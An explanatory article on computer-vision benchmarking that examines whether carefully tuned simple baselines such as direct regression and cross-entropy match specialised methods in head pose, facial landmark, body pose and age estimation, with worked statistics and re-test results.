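# Whether Carefully Tuned Simple Baselines Match Sophisticated Methods on Computer-Vision Benchmarks

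## How a vision benchmark comparison works

Computer vision is the branch of computer science concerned with extracting information from images, such as which animal a photograph shows, where a tumour ends in a scan, or how old a person is. Since the early 2010s, most of its methods have been neural networks, which are large formulas with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a computer sets by working through examples. Researchers regularly propose new networks and new ways of training them, and they mostly justify a proposal by its score on a benchmark, a public dataset with a fixed task and scoring rule for comparing methods. They compare the new method with a simpler or older one, called the baseline.

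Benchmark comparisons go back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. It gave researchers common data and a concrete problem, then scored their systems on data they had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace how this funding tool became the main way to justify a new algorithm. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), reviewed 107 analyses of machine-learning evaluations, in vision and elsewhere, and found the same faults recurring across fields, including poorly tuned baselines. This fault raises the question of how often a plain network would have done just as well if trained with the same care as its rivals.

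### From photographs to a number in a table

One example is predicting a person's age from a photograph. A team divides a collection of face photographs with known ages into three parts. It fits the network's weights on the training set, chooses between settings on the validation set, and keeps the test set for the final score. This example broadly follows *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (Paplhám and Franc, 2023), which puts 60% of the photographs into training and 20% into each of the other parts. All pictures of one person go into the same part, because a test on faces from the training set would be too easy.

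The team usually starts with a backbone, a general-purpose network that turns an image into features, which are numbers summarising the image's content. ResNet-50, a widely used backbone with 50 layers, produces 2,048 features per photograph. Other people have already trained the backbone on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Training on a large dataset before the task of interest is called pretraining. For age estimation, a second round of pretraining may follow on IMDB-WIKI, a large set of celebrity photographs with known ages.

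A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet ends in a layer with one output for each of the 1,000 classes. The team replaces that layer with a single linear output, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is the predicted age in years. Lathuilière, Mesejo and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Regression*, call a standard network with such a last layer "vanilla deep regression"; a plainer name is direct regression. Regression means predicting a quantity, while classification means picking a category. With more outputs, the same design predicts coordinates. Ten outputs, for example, give the horizontal and vertical positions of five points on a face.

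The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained network further on the task's own photographs. The computer takes a batch of, say, 100 photographs, estimates an age for each, and uses a loss function to measure how far the estimates are from the true ages. Training minimises this loss, which is often the squared error averaged over the batch. The computer then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch, and a run might last 50 epochs.

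The loss can differ from the reported score. For age estimation, the usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the prediction error, so lower is better. If the predictions for three photographs are off by 2, 5 and 8 years, the MAE is 5 years. The mean squared error is 31, and the 8-year mistake accounts for more than two thirds of it. Training with squared error therefore puts the most weight on reducing large mistakes, and a researcher may reasonably think that another loss would work better for age estimation. New loss functions are among the most common innovations in this field.

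The size of the steps, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter: a setting that the researcher chooses and that training leaves alone. Batch size and the number of epochs are others. These choices matter. With too high a learning rate, training can run out of control; with too low a one, it crawls. Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters, and the honest way to do it is to train the network under many candidate settings and compare the validation scores. The full set of choices makes up the training recipe. Besides the hyperparameters already named, it covers:

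- data augmentation, such as random mirroring and cropping of the training images;
- the optimizer, the rule that turns the calculated directions into steps;
- the schedule by which the learning rate changes during training;
- regularisation, which means any measure that keeps the network from merely memorising its training examples.

Chance also affects the score. The new output layer starts from random weights, and the photographs arrive in random order with random crops. A number called the random seed determines all three. Changing the seed gives a slightly different network with a different score, and for some tasks that difference is as large as the reported gains.

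After each epoch the team measures the MAE on the validation set, and at the end it keeps the version with the lowest value. It then evaluates that version once on the test set. The result, say 4.50 years, goes into a table beside the results of earlier methods. The team often copies those earlier results from the original papers instead of running the methods itself, and the split, image size or backbone may have been different. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for research students, Lones (2021) warns against concluding that a new model is better because it reaches 95% accuracy and earlier work reached 94%.

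### Three claims behind one number

Suppose the table gives 4.50 years for direct regression and 4.45 for a new system with a special loss function. Readers tend to infer three claims at once from this difference.

One claim is that the new system scores higher on this benchmark. It concerns two trained networks and one set of test photographs, and anyone who has the networks and the photographs can check it.

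Another claim is that the special loss caused the gain. This claim needs much more evidence, because everything else about the two systems has to be equal. If the new system also had a newer backbone or larger images, each of those is a confound, meaning a difference other than the claimed innovation that could explain the gain. The usual check is an ablation, in which the researcher removes the innovation, leaves everything else the same, trains again and compares the results. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) complains that researchers too often propose many changes together without a proper ablation, so nobody can tell which change produced the gain. The claim about the score can be true even if the claim about the cause is false. That matters little to someone who only wants a working age estimator, but a researcher who spends the next year refining the special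 loss may be wasting their time.

The remaining claim is about recurrence: the gain would appear again on new data or in a new training run. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the data side as a problem of estimation. The error on the test set estimates the expected error, meaning the average error over an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. They give three conditions that together make this a sound estimate:

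- the test data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them;
- the test images are independent draws from one and the same source;
- there are enough of them.

Somewhat weaker conditions can also suffice. But even when all three hold, the conclusion applies only to further photographs from that source. It doesn't establish whether the gain would survive on a collection with other cameras and other faces. Liao and colleagues similarly distinguish internal validity (whether the comparison is sound on this benchmark) from external validity (whether the result carries over to other problems).

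Lones distinguishes a model instance, the network from one training run, from the general method that produced it. The 4.45 comes from one instance, so a new training run tests whether the gain recurs. If the 4.45 came from a lucky seed, the special loss did not cause the gain, so repeated runs are also evidence about cause.

### How a comparison can mislead

The faults below often occur together.

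- An untuned baseline. Authors have every reason to look for settings under which their own method does well, and much less reason to do so for the method they hope to beat. If the new system has gone through a long search and the baseline runs on default settings, part of the gap is the search.
- Another backbone. A team builds its method on ResNet-50 and copies a baseline figure that an older, weaker network produced. Liao and colleagues found mismatched backbones and unequal tuning budgets in one area after another.
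- More pretraining data. A network that has been through IMDB-WIKI has already trained on a great many faces with known ages before fine-tuning begins. A rival with only ImageNet behind it has not.
- Test-set feedback, which means choosing settings or a stopping point by the test score. If a team measures the test error after each of 50 epochs and reports the lowest value, it has picked the moment at which chance happened to help most, and the reported error is too low. This is an obvious temptation when there is no validation set.
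- A single run, which cannot separate a better method from a better seed.
- A small test set, on which a handful of unusually easy or hard photographs can reverse a ranking.

Even if every team uses the test set only once, a field that compares hundreds of models on it will tend to pick a winner that happens to suit those particular images. However, Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reuse led to little or no overfitting (fitting the peculiarities of the test images) on several popular benchmarks. Most of that evidence concerns classification, and they suspect that overfitting is worse on regression benchmarks.

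Re-tests need the same scrutiny as the papers they correct, because comparisons that favor simple baselines can have these faults too. A researcher who wants to show that a simple baseline is good enough can tune it for weeks and run the rival methods once with default settings. Giving every method identical settings doesn't guarantee a fair test either, since a learning rate that works well with one loss function may work poorly with another.

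### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Three statistical terms describe how reliable a score is. In an example with invented figures, the team trains both systems five times. Each run uses a new random seed, which also determines how the photographs are split, and both systems get the same split.

| Run | Direct regression, MAE | Special loss, MAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
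| 1 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4.45 | 4.39 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 4.47 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 4.60 | 4.55 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 4.50 | 4.45 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Standard error | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.40 to 4.60 | 4.36 to 4.54 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

The standard deviation measures how much a method's score varies from one training run to the next. For direct regression it is about 0.08 years, so a single run's score could easily be that far from the mean.

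The standard error measures how precisely the five runs estimate the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.08 divided by 2.24, or about 0.04. More runs shrink the standard error without making the method's results less variable. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, remarks that many authors print the standard error because it makes their data look less variable, so a reader who sees "4.50 ± 0.04" should check whether 0.04 is the standard deviation or the standard error.

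A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that would cover the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. With many runs, it extends about two standard errors either side of the mean. With fewer runs it must be wider, about 2.8 standard errors either side for five runs. Error bars commonly extend only one standard error either side of the mean. This gives a 68% interval with large samples but only a 58% interval with three runs, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*.

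The last column shows that the special loss came out ahead on every split, a gain that a reader would probably dismiss after looking only at the two systems' heavily overlapping intervals. A hard split raises both errors together, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared variation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) therefore recommends the interval for the paired difference when claiming that one method improves on another. The true uncertainty is still somewhat larger than the table suggests, because the five splits share many photographs and the runs are not fully independent. The interval also covers only this collection of photographs. The gain of 0.05 years is about 18 days, which hardly any user of an age estimator would notice.

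### What "simple" can mean

A baseline can be simple in its loss function. Squared error is the plain choice for regression, and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, can be used for age estimation if each year is its own class. Such a baseline may use the same backbone as the specialised method.

A baseline can also have a simple architecture, such as a single standard network, while competing methods chain several networks together or add parts built for the task.

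A simple baseline can also involve no learning for the task. To guess an age, a program could find the most similar photograph in the training set and copy the age attached to it. Liao and colleagues count such retrieval, along with linear models, among the simple methods that researchers neglect. Retrieval usually still depends on earlier training, though, because it compares features from a pretrained network. For other tasks, a program can calculate the answer from matching points in two images if the geometry of the scene is known.

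A method can be simple in any of these senses and still be large and take a lot of compute. Direct regression with ResNet-50 uses more than 20 million weights and pretraining on over a million images, and a proper hyperparameter search may mean training it dozens of times. It is simple because almost nothing in it is specific to estimating age. With a different number of outputs, the same network can learn to predict the angle of a head or the position of an elbow.

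## Direct regression for head pose, facial landmarks and body pose

By 2018, many pose-estimation systems chained several networks together or built in assumptions about the human body. Lathuilière and colleagues tested how close a standard network with a linear output layer could come to the performance of these systems. They used two backbones pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16, and trained each configuration five times. The study took more than 1,000 training runs and about 110 days of GPU time.

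### Datasets and design

They chose four datasets:

- Biwi contains over 15,000 video frames of 20 people moving their heads in front of a Kinect camera. The network predicts three angles: pitch (nodding), yaw (turning to the side) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder).
- FLD, short for facial landmark detection, combines two collections with 13,466 face images in all. The network predicts the positions of the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.
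- Parse has only 305 photographs of people, each with 14 marked joints.
- MPII has about 25,000 images of more than 40,000 people in over 400 activities. Its organisers withhold the test labels and limit submissions, so Lathuilière and colleagues divided the labelled images into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

For each backbone they picked an optimizer and a batch size, then fixed a starting configuration with squared error as the loss. They stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for four epochs. Because testing every combination would have taken too long, they then changed one choice at a time, such as the loss, the number of layers to fine-tune or the cropping of the images. For the comparison with published methods they used the starting configuration, with the best and the worst crop on three datasets, so these are not necessarily the best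 networks they could have trained.

### Results against published methods

The table gives the median and best scores from the five runs, using the best crop in experiments that compared several. The published scores come from the original papers.

| Dataset and measure | Network | Median run | Best run | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biwi, mean error in degrees (lower is better) | ResNet-50 | 4.10 | 3.88 | 3.62 |
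| FLD, failures in % (lower is better) | ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Parse, correct limbs in % (higher is better) | VGG-16 | 64.4 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| MPII, correct joints in % (higher is better) | VGG-16 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 92.4 |
| MPII, correct joints in % (higher is better) | ResNet-50 | 61.1 | 67.5 | 92.4 |

Biwi error is the MAE averaged over the three angles. The best published method came from largely the same team a year earlier, and both studies split the people into training and test sets the same way, which makes this the cleanest of the four comparisons. ResNet-50 was more accurate than that method on yaw (2.39 degrees against 3.12) but less accurate on pitch and roll. The other published errors ranged from 3.73 degrees, for a system with extra training data, to 5.94.

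On FLD, a landmark counts as a failure if the prediction is off by more than 5% of the width of the box around the face. Direct regression's failure rate was only 0.23 percentage points higher than that of the best rival, a 2013 cascade in which later networks refine the first network's guess. Every failure rate that Lathuilière and colleagues report for a single landmark corresponds to a whole number of faces out of 249, so the test set apparently had 249 faces and 1,245 landmarks. Direct regression failed on ten of those landmarks, and three fewer failures would have closed the gap. The cascade's rates, such as 0.33% and 0.67%, don't correspond to whole numbers out of 249, so they probably come from a different set of faces.

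Parse results are measured by the strict percentage of correct parts (PCP), which counts a limb as correct if its predicted ends lie within half the limb's length of the true ones. Lathuilière and colleagues describe direct regression as competitive with half of the published methods, which is a little generous because the median run beat two of the six. The test photographs probably differed here too. The head and torso scores of direct regression are consistent with a test set of 61 people, while those of several rivals are consistent with one of 205. If the test sets did differ in this way, direct regression also had more of the 305 photographs to learn from.

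MPII uses PCKh, the percentage of joints that a method places within half a head's height of their true position. Direct regression scored about 30 points below the best method and 18 below the weakest one listed. Lathuilière and colleagues concluded that the complexity of specialised methods is justified for body pose, because these methods exploit knowledge of the body, such as which joints a limb connects. Later results cast doubt on how much of the gap this knowledge explains.

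### How cropping changes the ranking

Both networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels. For Biwi, Lathuilière and colleagues cut a window of 64, 128 or 224 pixels around the face, then enlarged or padded the smaller windows to full size. The table shows three of the seven variants, with the 95% confidence interval for the median error in degrees.

| Window | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels, enlarged | 4.06 to 4.21 | 2.98 to 3.07 |
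| 64 pixels, padded with zeros | 4.80 to 5.02 | 3.29 to 3.42 |
| 224 pixels | 3.66 to 3.79 | 3.60 to 3.71 |

These figures are medians over test images. The same ResNet-50 set-up has a median error near 3 degrees and a mean of 4.10, presumably because some large errors pull the mean up.

The 224-pixel window was the best choice for VGG-16 and the worst for ResNet-50. A researcher who compared the two networks on enlarged 64-pixel windows would report that ResNet-50's error is more than a degree lower. On 224-pixel windows that lead almost disappears, and Lathuilière and colleagues say that this choice would favour VGG-16. VGG-16 does have the lower mean error in the median run, at 4.14 degrees against 4.20, but ResNet-50 is still slightly ahead by median error. This very small reversal on one measure matters less than the loss of ResNet-50's one-degree lead.

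Cropping had an even larger effect on facial landmarks. When the box around the face was 50% larger on every side, ResNet-50's failure rate in the median run rose from 0.80% to 7.15%. If a paper used that crop for the baseline and a tight one for a new method, the new method would appear to reduce failures about ninefold even if it were no better. Cropping and alignment also affect age estimation, as a later section describes.

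Lathuilière and colleagues conclude that preprocessing generally matters more than changes to the network. Their summary chart supports this only because they left out clearly bad options. For instance, fine-tuning too few layers of ResNet-50 raised the median error on Biwi from about 3.5 degrees at the best depth to almost 9.

### What the significance tests measure

The study uses two statistical tools to judge which configurations are better. One is the confidence interval for the median. Its endpoints are found by sorting the *n* errors from smallest to largest and taking the values at positions *n*/2 − 0.98√*n* and *n*/2 + 0.98√*n*, both rounded up. With 1,000 errors, the interval runs from the 470th to the 531st. The errors did not follow a bell curve, and this method doesn't require them to.

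The other tool is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two configurations on the same items. Suppose network A has a larger error than network B on four images, by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 degrees, and a smaller error on a fifth, by 0.1. The test ranks the differences by size, from 1 for the 0.1-degree difference to 5 for the 0.5-degree one. The ranks favouring B add up to 14, and the only rank favouring A is 1. If the networks were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either network, and the two sums would usually be closer. Of the 32 possible patterns of signs, four are at least this lopsided, so the p-value is 4/32, or 12.5%.

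Comparing every pair of seven ways of cropping takes 21 tests. If the tests were independent and each used the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about two in three. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5% across all the tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next smallest with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

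The procedure is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether the tests compare training runs or images. With five training runs per configuration, the most extreme result is that one side wins all five, which has a p-value of 2/32, or 6.25%, so a test on five pairs of run scores could never reach the 5% level. The study's tables contain many p-values below 0.001 because its tests use the error on each image. These tests show whether the trained networks would probably also differ on more images of the same kind. They are much weaker evidence that the better configuration would win again after retraining.

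The Biwi tests give too much confidence even in conclusions about new images. The frames come from videos of a few people, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames carry far less information than a thousand unrelated photographs.

Across retraining runs, VGG-16 with a 64-pixel window padded with zeros had a mean error of 6.33 degrees in its median run and 4.25 in its best. Almost all of the difference came from pitch, where the error was 10.11 degrees in the median run and 4.75 in the best. The two runs are about 2.1 degrees apart, although this configuration's confidence interval is only 0.22 degrees wide. That gap is also larger than the 0.48 degrees between direct regression and the best published method on Biwi. Most configurations were steadier, and a later section covers the effect of random seeds in general.

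Lathuilière and colleagues could not run statistical tests comparing their networks with the published methods, because they did not have those methods' errors on each image. They warn that the published scores probably come from single runs, often with preprocessing that the original papers do not fully describe. A published score may come from a lucky run, which would make the median of five runs look worse than it should. Using the best run instead could favor their networks, because that run is chosen by its test score. VGG-16's best run reached 3.68 degrees on Biwi, close to the published 3.62, but its median run is the fairer figure.

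### Heatmaps against coordinates

Most of the leading body-pose systems on MPII produced a heatmap for each joint instead of predicting its coordinates directly. A heatmap is a coarse grid over the image, often 64 by 64 cells, with a score in every cell, and the cell with the highest score is the predicted position. In training, the target is a grid with a small blob of high values around the true position, so the network gets feedback on every cell instead of on two coordinates.

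Lathuilière and colleagues also tried heatmaps, with poor results. On MPII, the median error with ResNet-50 was about 18 pixels, twice that of direct regression. On Parse it was almost four times as large. They tried other optimization settings and a different architecture without success, and concluded that heatmaps do not suit plain networks.

Their design may also explain why heatmaps did worse. To get a fine enough grid, they attached the heatmap output to an early stage of the backbone, where the features form a grid of about 55 by 55 cells, and left out the later stages. For ResNet-50, they removed the last three of its five blocks. Early layers respond to small patches of the image, which may be enough to recognise the corner of a mouth but not to tell a left wrist from a right one. The errors fit this explanation, since heatmaps were only slightly worse than direct regression on facial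 landmarks but far worse on bodies.

In the same year, *Simple Baselines for Human Pose Estimation and Tracking* (Xiao, Wu and Wei, 2018) showed that a plain backbone works well with heatmaps. Xiao, Wu and Wei kept the whole ResNet and added three deconvolution layers to enlarge the coarse final features into a finer grid. Their best model outscored the winner of the previous year's main body-pose competition. The design of the 2018 re-test had therefore put heatmaps at a disadvantage.

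The plain method was also at a disadvantage. Two other papers, *Integral Human Pose Regression* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) and *Human Pose Regression with Residual Log-likelihood Estimation* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2021), compared direct regression with heatmaps on MPII, using ResNet-50 as the backbone for both methods.

| ResNet-50 on MPII, PCKh | Direct regression | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
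| Lathuilière and colleagues | 61.1 (median run), 67.5 (best run) | not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 83.8 | 87.1 |

The test images differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but a gap of about 20 points between versions of the same simple method is too large to ignore. Sun and colleagues trained with absolute error, which they found consistently better than squared error, and added shifted, rescaled, rotated and mirrored copies of the images. Lathuilière and colleagues used only mirroring on MPII to save time. They also found that training with absolute error cut ResNet-50's median error on MPII by about a quarter, but their comparison with published methods used the starting configuration with squared error.

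Heatmaps beat direct regression by two or three points in the two later comparisons, while in the 2018 study direct regression scored more than 30 points below the best specialised system. Most of that deficit probably came from the training recipe. Direct regression beat heatmaps, 25.0 to 17.2, when Sun and colleagues counted a joint as correct only within a tenth of a head length. A coarse grid limits the precision of heatmaps, so they averaged the positions of all cells, weighted by score, instead of taking the highest-scoring cell. This raised the strict score to 29.3 and the ordinary score to 87.3.

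### Body pose after 2018

Researchers then moved to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with about 250,000 people. Methods are scored by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. AP depends on how close the predicted joints are to the true ones, relative to the person's size, and is averaged over ten levels of strictness. A method also scores higher if it gives its more accurate poses higher confidence.

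Xiao and colleagues reached 73.7 AP with their deepest backbone. They did not claim that their algorithm was superior or that their comparison was complete or fair, since they had copied the results of competing methods. Their caution was sensible, because in their own experiments with ResNet-50, changing only the image size moved the score from 60.6 to 72.2, while their lead over the strongest competing method was at most 1.8 points at equal image size and backbone.

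Coordinate regression caught up three years later through a change of loss. Li and colleagues started from the fact that every regression loss assumes something about how errors are distributed. Suppose the true coordinate *x* follows a bell curve around the prediction *μ* with spread *σ*. Making the observed data as probable as possible then means minimising

log *σ* + (*x* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²).

If *σ* is the same for all images, only the squared error is left to minimise. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, leads to absolute error in the same way. But some joints are much harder to locate than others, for example when a table hides an ankle, so Li and colleagues let the network predict a *σ* for every joint. A larger *σ*, which represents greater uncertainty, reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the log *σ* term.

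Their full method, residual log-likelihood estimation, also learns the shape of the distribution. A small extra network, called a normalizing flow, learns how the real errors depart from the assumed curve. Only training uses it, so predictions take no longer. They compared the losses on COCO with ResNet-50:

| Training method | AP |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 36.6 |
| Absolute error | 58.1 |
| Bell curve with predicted spread | 60.2 |
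| Laplace distribution with predicted spread | 67.4 |
| Residual log-likelihood estimation | 70.5 |
| The same, with a backbone pretrained on heatmaps | 71.3 |
| Heatmaps, in the design of Xiao and colleagues | 71.0 |

Replacing squared error with absolute error gained more than 21 points. The full method added another 12.4, of which 9.3 came from using a Laplace distribution with predicted spread, which needs no flow. Part of this gain may reflect better confidence scores instead of better positions, because the system also uses the predicted spread to judge which poses are reliable. On MPII, where the measure doesn't use confidence, the full method gained only about two points over direct regression and scored 85.5 to 85.8, compared with 87.1 for heatmaps.

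The regression method beat heatmaps on COCO by 0.3 points, and needed heatmap pretraining to do so. Its advantage in computation is clearer, at 4.0 billion operations per image against 9.7 billion. Its architecture is simple, with a lighter output stage than the heatmap baseline, but its loss is more sophisticated.

The next influential baseline, *ViTPose* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), kept heatmaps and simplified the rest of the method. It used a plain vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. The team pretrained the network to fill in hidden parts of images, then added a small stage to produce heatmaps. The largest model had about a billion weights and scored 80.9 AP on COCO, the best result at the time. Like Xiao's team, they did not claim that their algorithm was superior.

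Xu and colleagues also simplified the heatmap stage, replacing the deconvolution layers with ordinary image enlargement and one small layer. With their smallest transformer, the score fell only from 75.8 to 75.5, but with ResNet-50 it fell from 71.8 to 53.1. They attribute the difference to the transformer's stronger features. A researcher who tried the simpler stage only on ResNet-50 could easily have concluded, as Lathuilière and colleagues did, that plain networks and heatmaps do not work well together.

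### Head pose on Biwi in 2026

Published Biwi errors are now well below the 4.10 degrees reported in 2018, but few can be compared with it directly. Lathuilière and colleagues trained on some of the people in Biwi and tested on others. Many later teams train on 300W-LP, a set of photographs in which software has turned the faces to new angles, and use Biwi only for testing.

Lindamulage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026), in *STAG-Net*, report both kinds of test. Their system runs an existing landmark detector, then feeds the landmark positions to a tiny network with at most 43,000 weights. Its error was 3.51 degrees after training on 300W-LP, and 2.39 after training on 16 of Biwi's 24 recordings and testing on the other eight. The second test is the closest to the 2018 design. However, Lindamulage and colleagues count only frames in which the detector finds a face, and detectors tend to fail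 at the extreme angles where estimation is hardest. They also took rival methods' accuracy from earlier papers.

Such copying is risky on this benchmark. In *VGGT-HPE*, Vasileiou, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) re-ran several methods with the same face detector. The error of TRG, a method that also models the geometry of the face, rose from a published 2.75 degrees to 5.15. Its original evaluation had skipped frames in which preprocessing found no face, and the TRG paper did not report this. 6DRepNet, a single network that predicts rotation from one photograph, had an error of 3.91 degrees, while two of the 2026 papers quote published figures of 3.47 and 3.78 for it.

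Vasileiou and colleagues also ran a controlled test of direct regression, training the same backbone on the same computer-generated faces in two ways. One version predicted the head's angles from a single image, with an error of 5.15 degrees. The other predicted the rotation between two images of the same person, with an error of 2.82 degrees. The design isolates the change in method well, but at test time the second version received the true pose in the first frame of every recording.

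In November 2026 the same group removed that help with *ReVA-HPE* (Vasileiou, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026), which builds a three-dimensional model of the person's head from one unlabelled photograph, renders it from known angles and compares each new image with the renderings. Its error on Biwi is 2.53 degrees, the lowest in the paper's shared comparison among methods that need no true pose. It takes almost ten seconds of computation per image, but a faster version takes a tenth of a second and has an error of 2.85 degrees.

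The runner-up, SemiUHPE, had an error of 3.20 degrees. Like direct regression, it needs only the image whose pose is being estimated, but it also learned from unlabelled photographs, so its training was less simple than in the 2018 study. On Biwi, it is more accurate than the new system when the person's reference photograph shows the head turned by more than 15 degrees. On a second dataset, FaMoS, its error was 2.86 degrees, against 3.78 for the new system, when the first available frame served as the reference.

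## Age estimation from face photographs

Paplhám and Franc estimate that about 70% of the papers that try to improve age estimation change only the last layer or the loss function of a standard network. That makes such methods easier to compare fairly than pose systems. Published errors fell for a decade, and researchers credited specialised losses. Paplhám and Franc trained six of these losses with the same backbone and data to find out how much of the progress they explain.

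### Why age invites special losses

Cross-entropy treats each year of age as a separate category and ignores the order of the years. For a photograph of a 30-year-old, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to age 30. If *p* is 0.4, the loss is 0.92 whether the other 60% sits on age 31 or on age 70. Direct regression respects the order, but its output has no limits and can even be negative. Ordinal losses keep the categories and add information about their order. The re-test covers six:

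- OR-CNN asks a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each age: is this person older than 20, older than 21, and so on.
- DLDL replaces the single correct category with a bell curve of probabilities around the true age, so that 29 and 31 count as nearly right.
- DLDL-v2 adds a penalty for the gap between the true age and the mean of the predicted distribution.
- SORD works like DLDL but uses a curve with a sharper peak.
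- Mean-variance loss keeps cross-entropy and adds two penalties, one for the squared gap between the predicted mean and the true age and one for the spread of the prediction.
- Unimodal loss pushes the network towards distributions with a single peak, concentrated around the true age.

Paplhám and Franc converted each predicted distribution to a single age by taking the median, which minimises the expected absolute error. They did this for cross-entropy as well, which strengthens the baseline because the median uses the order of the ages and the loss does not. Suppose a network gives 40% to age 30, 30% to age 40 and 30% to age 41. If these probabilities are right, predicting the most probable age, 30, gives an expected error of 6.3 years, while predicting the median, 40, gives 4.3 years.

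### Identity leakage

MORPH, the most popular dataset in the field, often includes several photographs of the same person, many of them taken at the same age. Most papers split it at random, so the same person can appear in both the training set and the test set. A network can then score well by matching a test face to a training photograph of the same person, which doesn't help it estimate the ages of people who aren't in the training set.

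Paplhám and Franc surveyed the age-estimation papers at two leading vision conferences since 2013, along with eight influential papers from elsewhere. Only two papers, about 10% of those using the MORPH dataset, kept all photographs of a person on the same side of the split between training and test data. Researchers also rarely published their random splits, and some splits put more people on both sides than others, so the errors reported in two papers may come from tests of unequal difficulty. AgeDB and AFAD, two other popular datasets, have the same problem.

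When Paplhám and Franc split MORPH so that no person appeared in both the training and test sets, almost every ResNet-50 they trained had an error between 2.74 and 3.01 years, whatever the loss. The exception was the unimodal loss, which failed to train properly from random weights. They attribute the published progress to random splits, which can put the same person in both sets, or to tuning for the best test score. However, none of their tables compares the same network under both kinds of split, so readers can't tell how much random splits lower the measured error.

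### The re-test and its results

Each method was tested with three sets of starting weights: random, pretrained on ImageNet, and pretrained on ImageNet and then IMDB-WIKI. Pretraining on IMDB-WIKI used cross-entropy, whichever loss the method used afterwards. Four of the seven datasets had five splits each, and no person appeared in more than one part of a split. CACD2000 and CLAP2016 each had one official split, and FG-NET was so small that it was used only for testing.

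When networks were trained from random weights, OR-CNN, DLDL and the mean-variance loss were significantly better than cross-entropy, but after either kind of pretraining, none of the specialised losses was significantly better. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in years. "Best special" is the specialised loss, out of six, with the lowest test error on that dataset. Choosing it by test error biases the comparison in favour of the specialised losses.

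| Dataset | Cross-entropy, ImageNet | Direct regression, ImageNet | Best special, ImageNet | Cross-entropy, IMDB-WIKI | Direct regression, IMDB-WIKI | Best special, IMDB-WIKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB | 7.20 | 6.54 | 6.51 | 5.81 | 6.23 | 5.78 |
| AFAD | 3.17 | 3.16 | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| CACD2000 | 4.59 | 4.52 | 4.42 | 3.96 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| CLAP2016 | 5.96 | 4.77 | 4.60 | 4.49 | 4.65 | 4.13 |
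| MORPH | 2.96 | 2.74 | 2.85 | 2.81 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| UTKFace | 4.75 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.72 | 4.36 |

Direct regression, trained here with absolute error, has lower error than cross-entropy on all six datasets after ImageNet pretraining, but higher error on all six after additional pretraining on IMDB-WIKI, a set of faces with known ages. On MORPH, the regression network pretrained only on ImageNet has the lowest error of any network in the study. The additional pretraining made regression slightly worse on AFAD, MORPH and UTKFace.

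This is probably because the IMDB-WIKI stage used cross-entropy, which left the backbone with features suited to classification. A fairer test of direct regression would have used a regression loss in that stage too. The ranking of the two simplest methods here depends on how the researchers prepared the backbone.

Paplhám and Franc call the differences between the methods negligible compared with other factors. That fits the IMDB-WIKI results on AgeDB, where seven of the eight methods have errors between 5.78 and 5.90 years and only direct regression falls outside that range. It fits the ImageNet results less well, since OR-CNN's error on CLAP2016 is 4.60 years, almost a quarter lower than cross-entropy's 5.96. CLAP2016 has fewer than 8,000 photographs, and building the order of the ages into the method seems to help most when a network has learned from few labelled faces. The choice of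 loss therefore still matters for someone who cannot pretrain on a large face collection.

### Loss functions against everything else

Paplhám and Franc also kept cross-entropy and changed other parts of the system one at a time. These are the results on AgeDB, with IMDB-WIKI pretraining unless the pretraining itself changed:

| What changed | Lowest MAE | Highest MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, without direct regression | 5.78 | 5.90 |
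| Loss, all eight methods | 5.78 | 6.23 |
| Alignment of the face | 5.84 | 5.93 |
| How much of the head is visible | 5.81 | 6.06 |
| Backbone: EfficientNet-B4, ResNet-50 or VGG-16 | 5.76 | 6.02 |
| Pretraining: none, ImageNet or IMDB-WIKI | 5.81 | 7.65 |
| Image size: 64, 128 or 256 pixels | 5.81 | 8.43 |

Increasing image resolution from 64 to 256 pixels cuts the error by 2.62 years, about 20 times the spread in error among the specialised losses and cross-entropy. Published systems have used images from 60 to 256 pixels, and newer papers tend to use larger ones. This confound alone could produce a steady decline in published errors.

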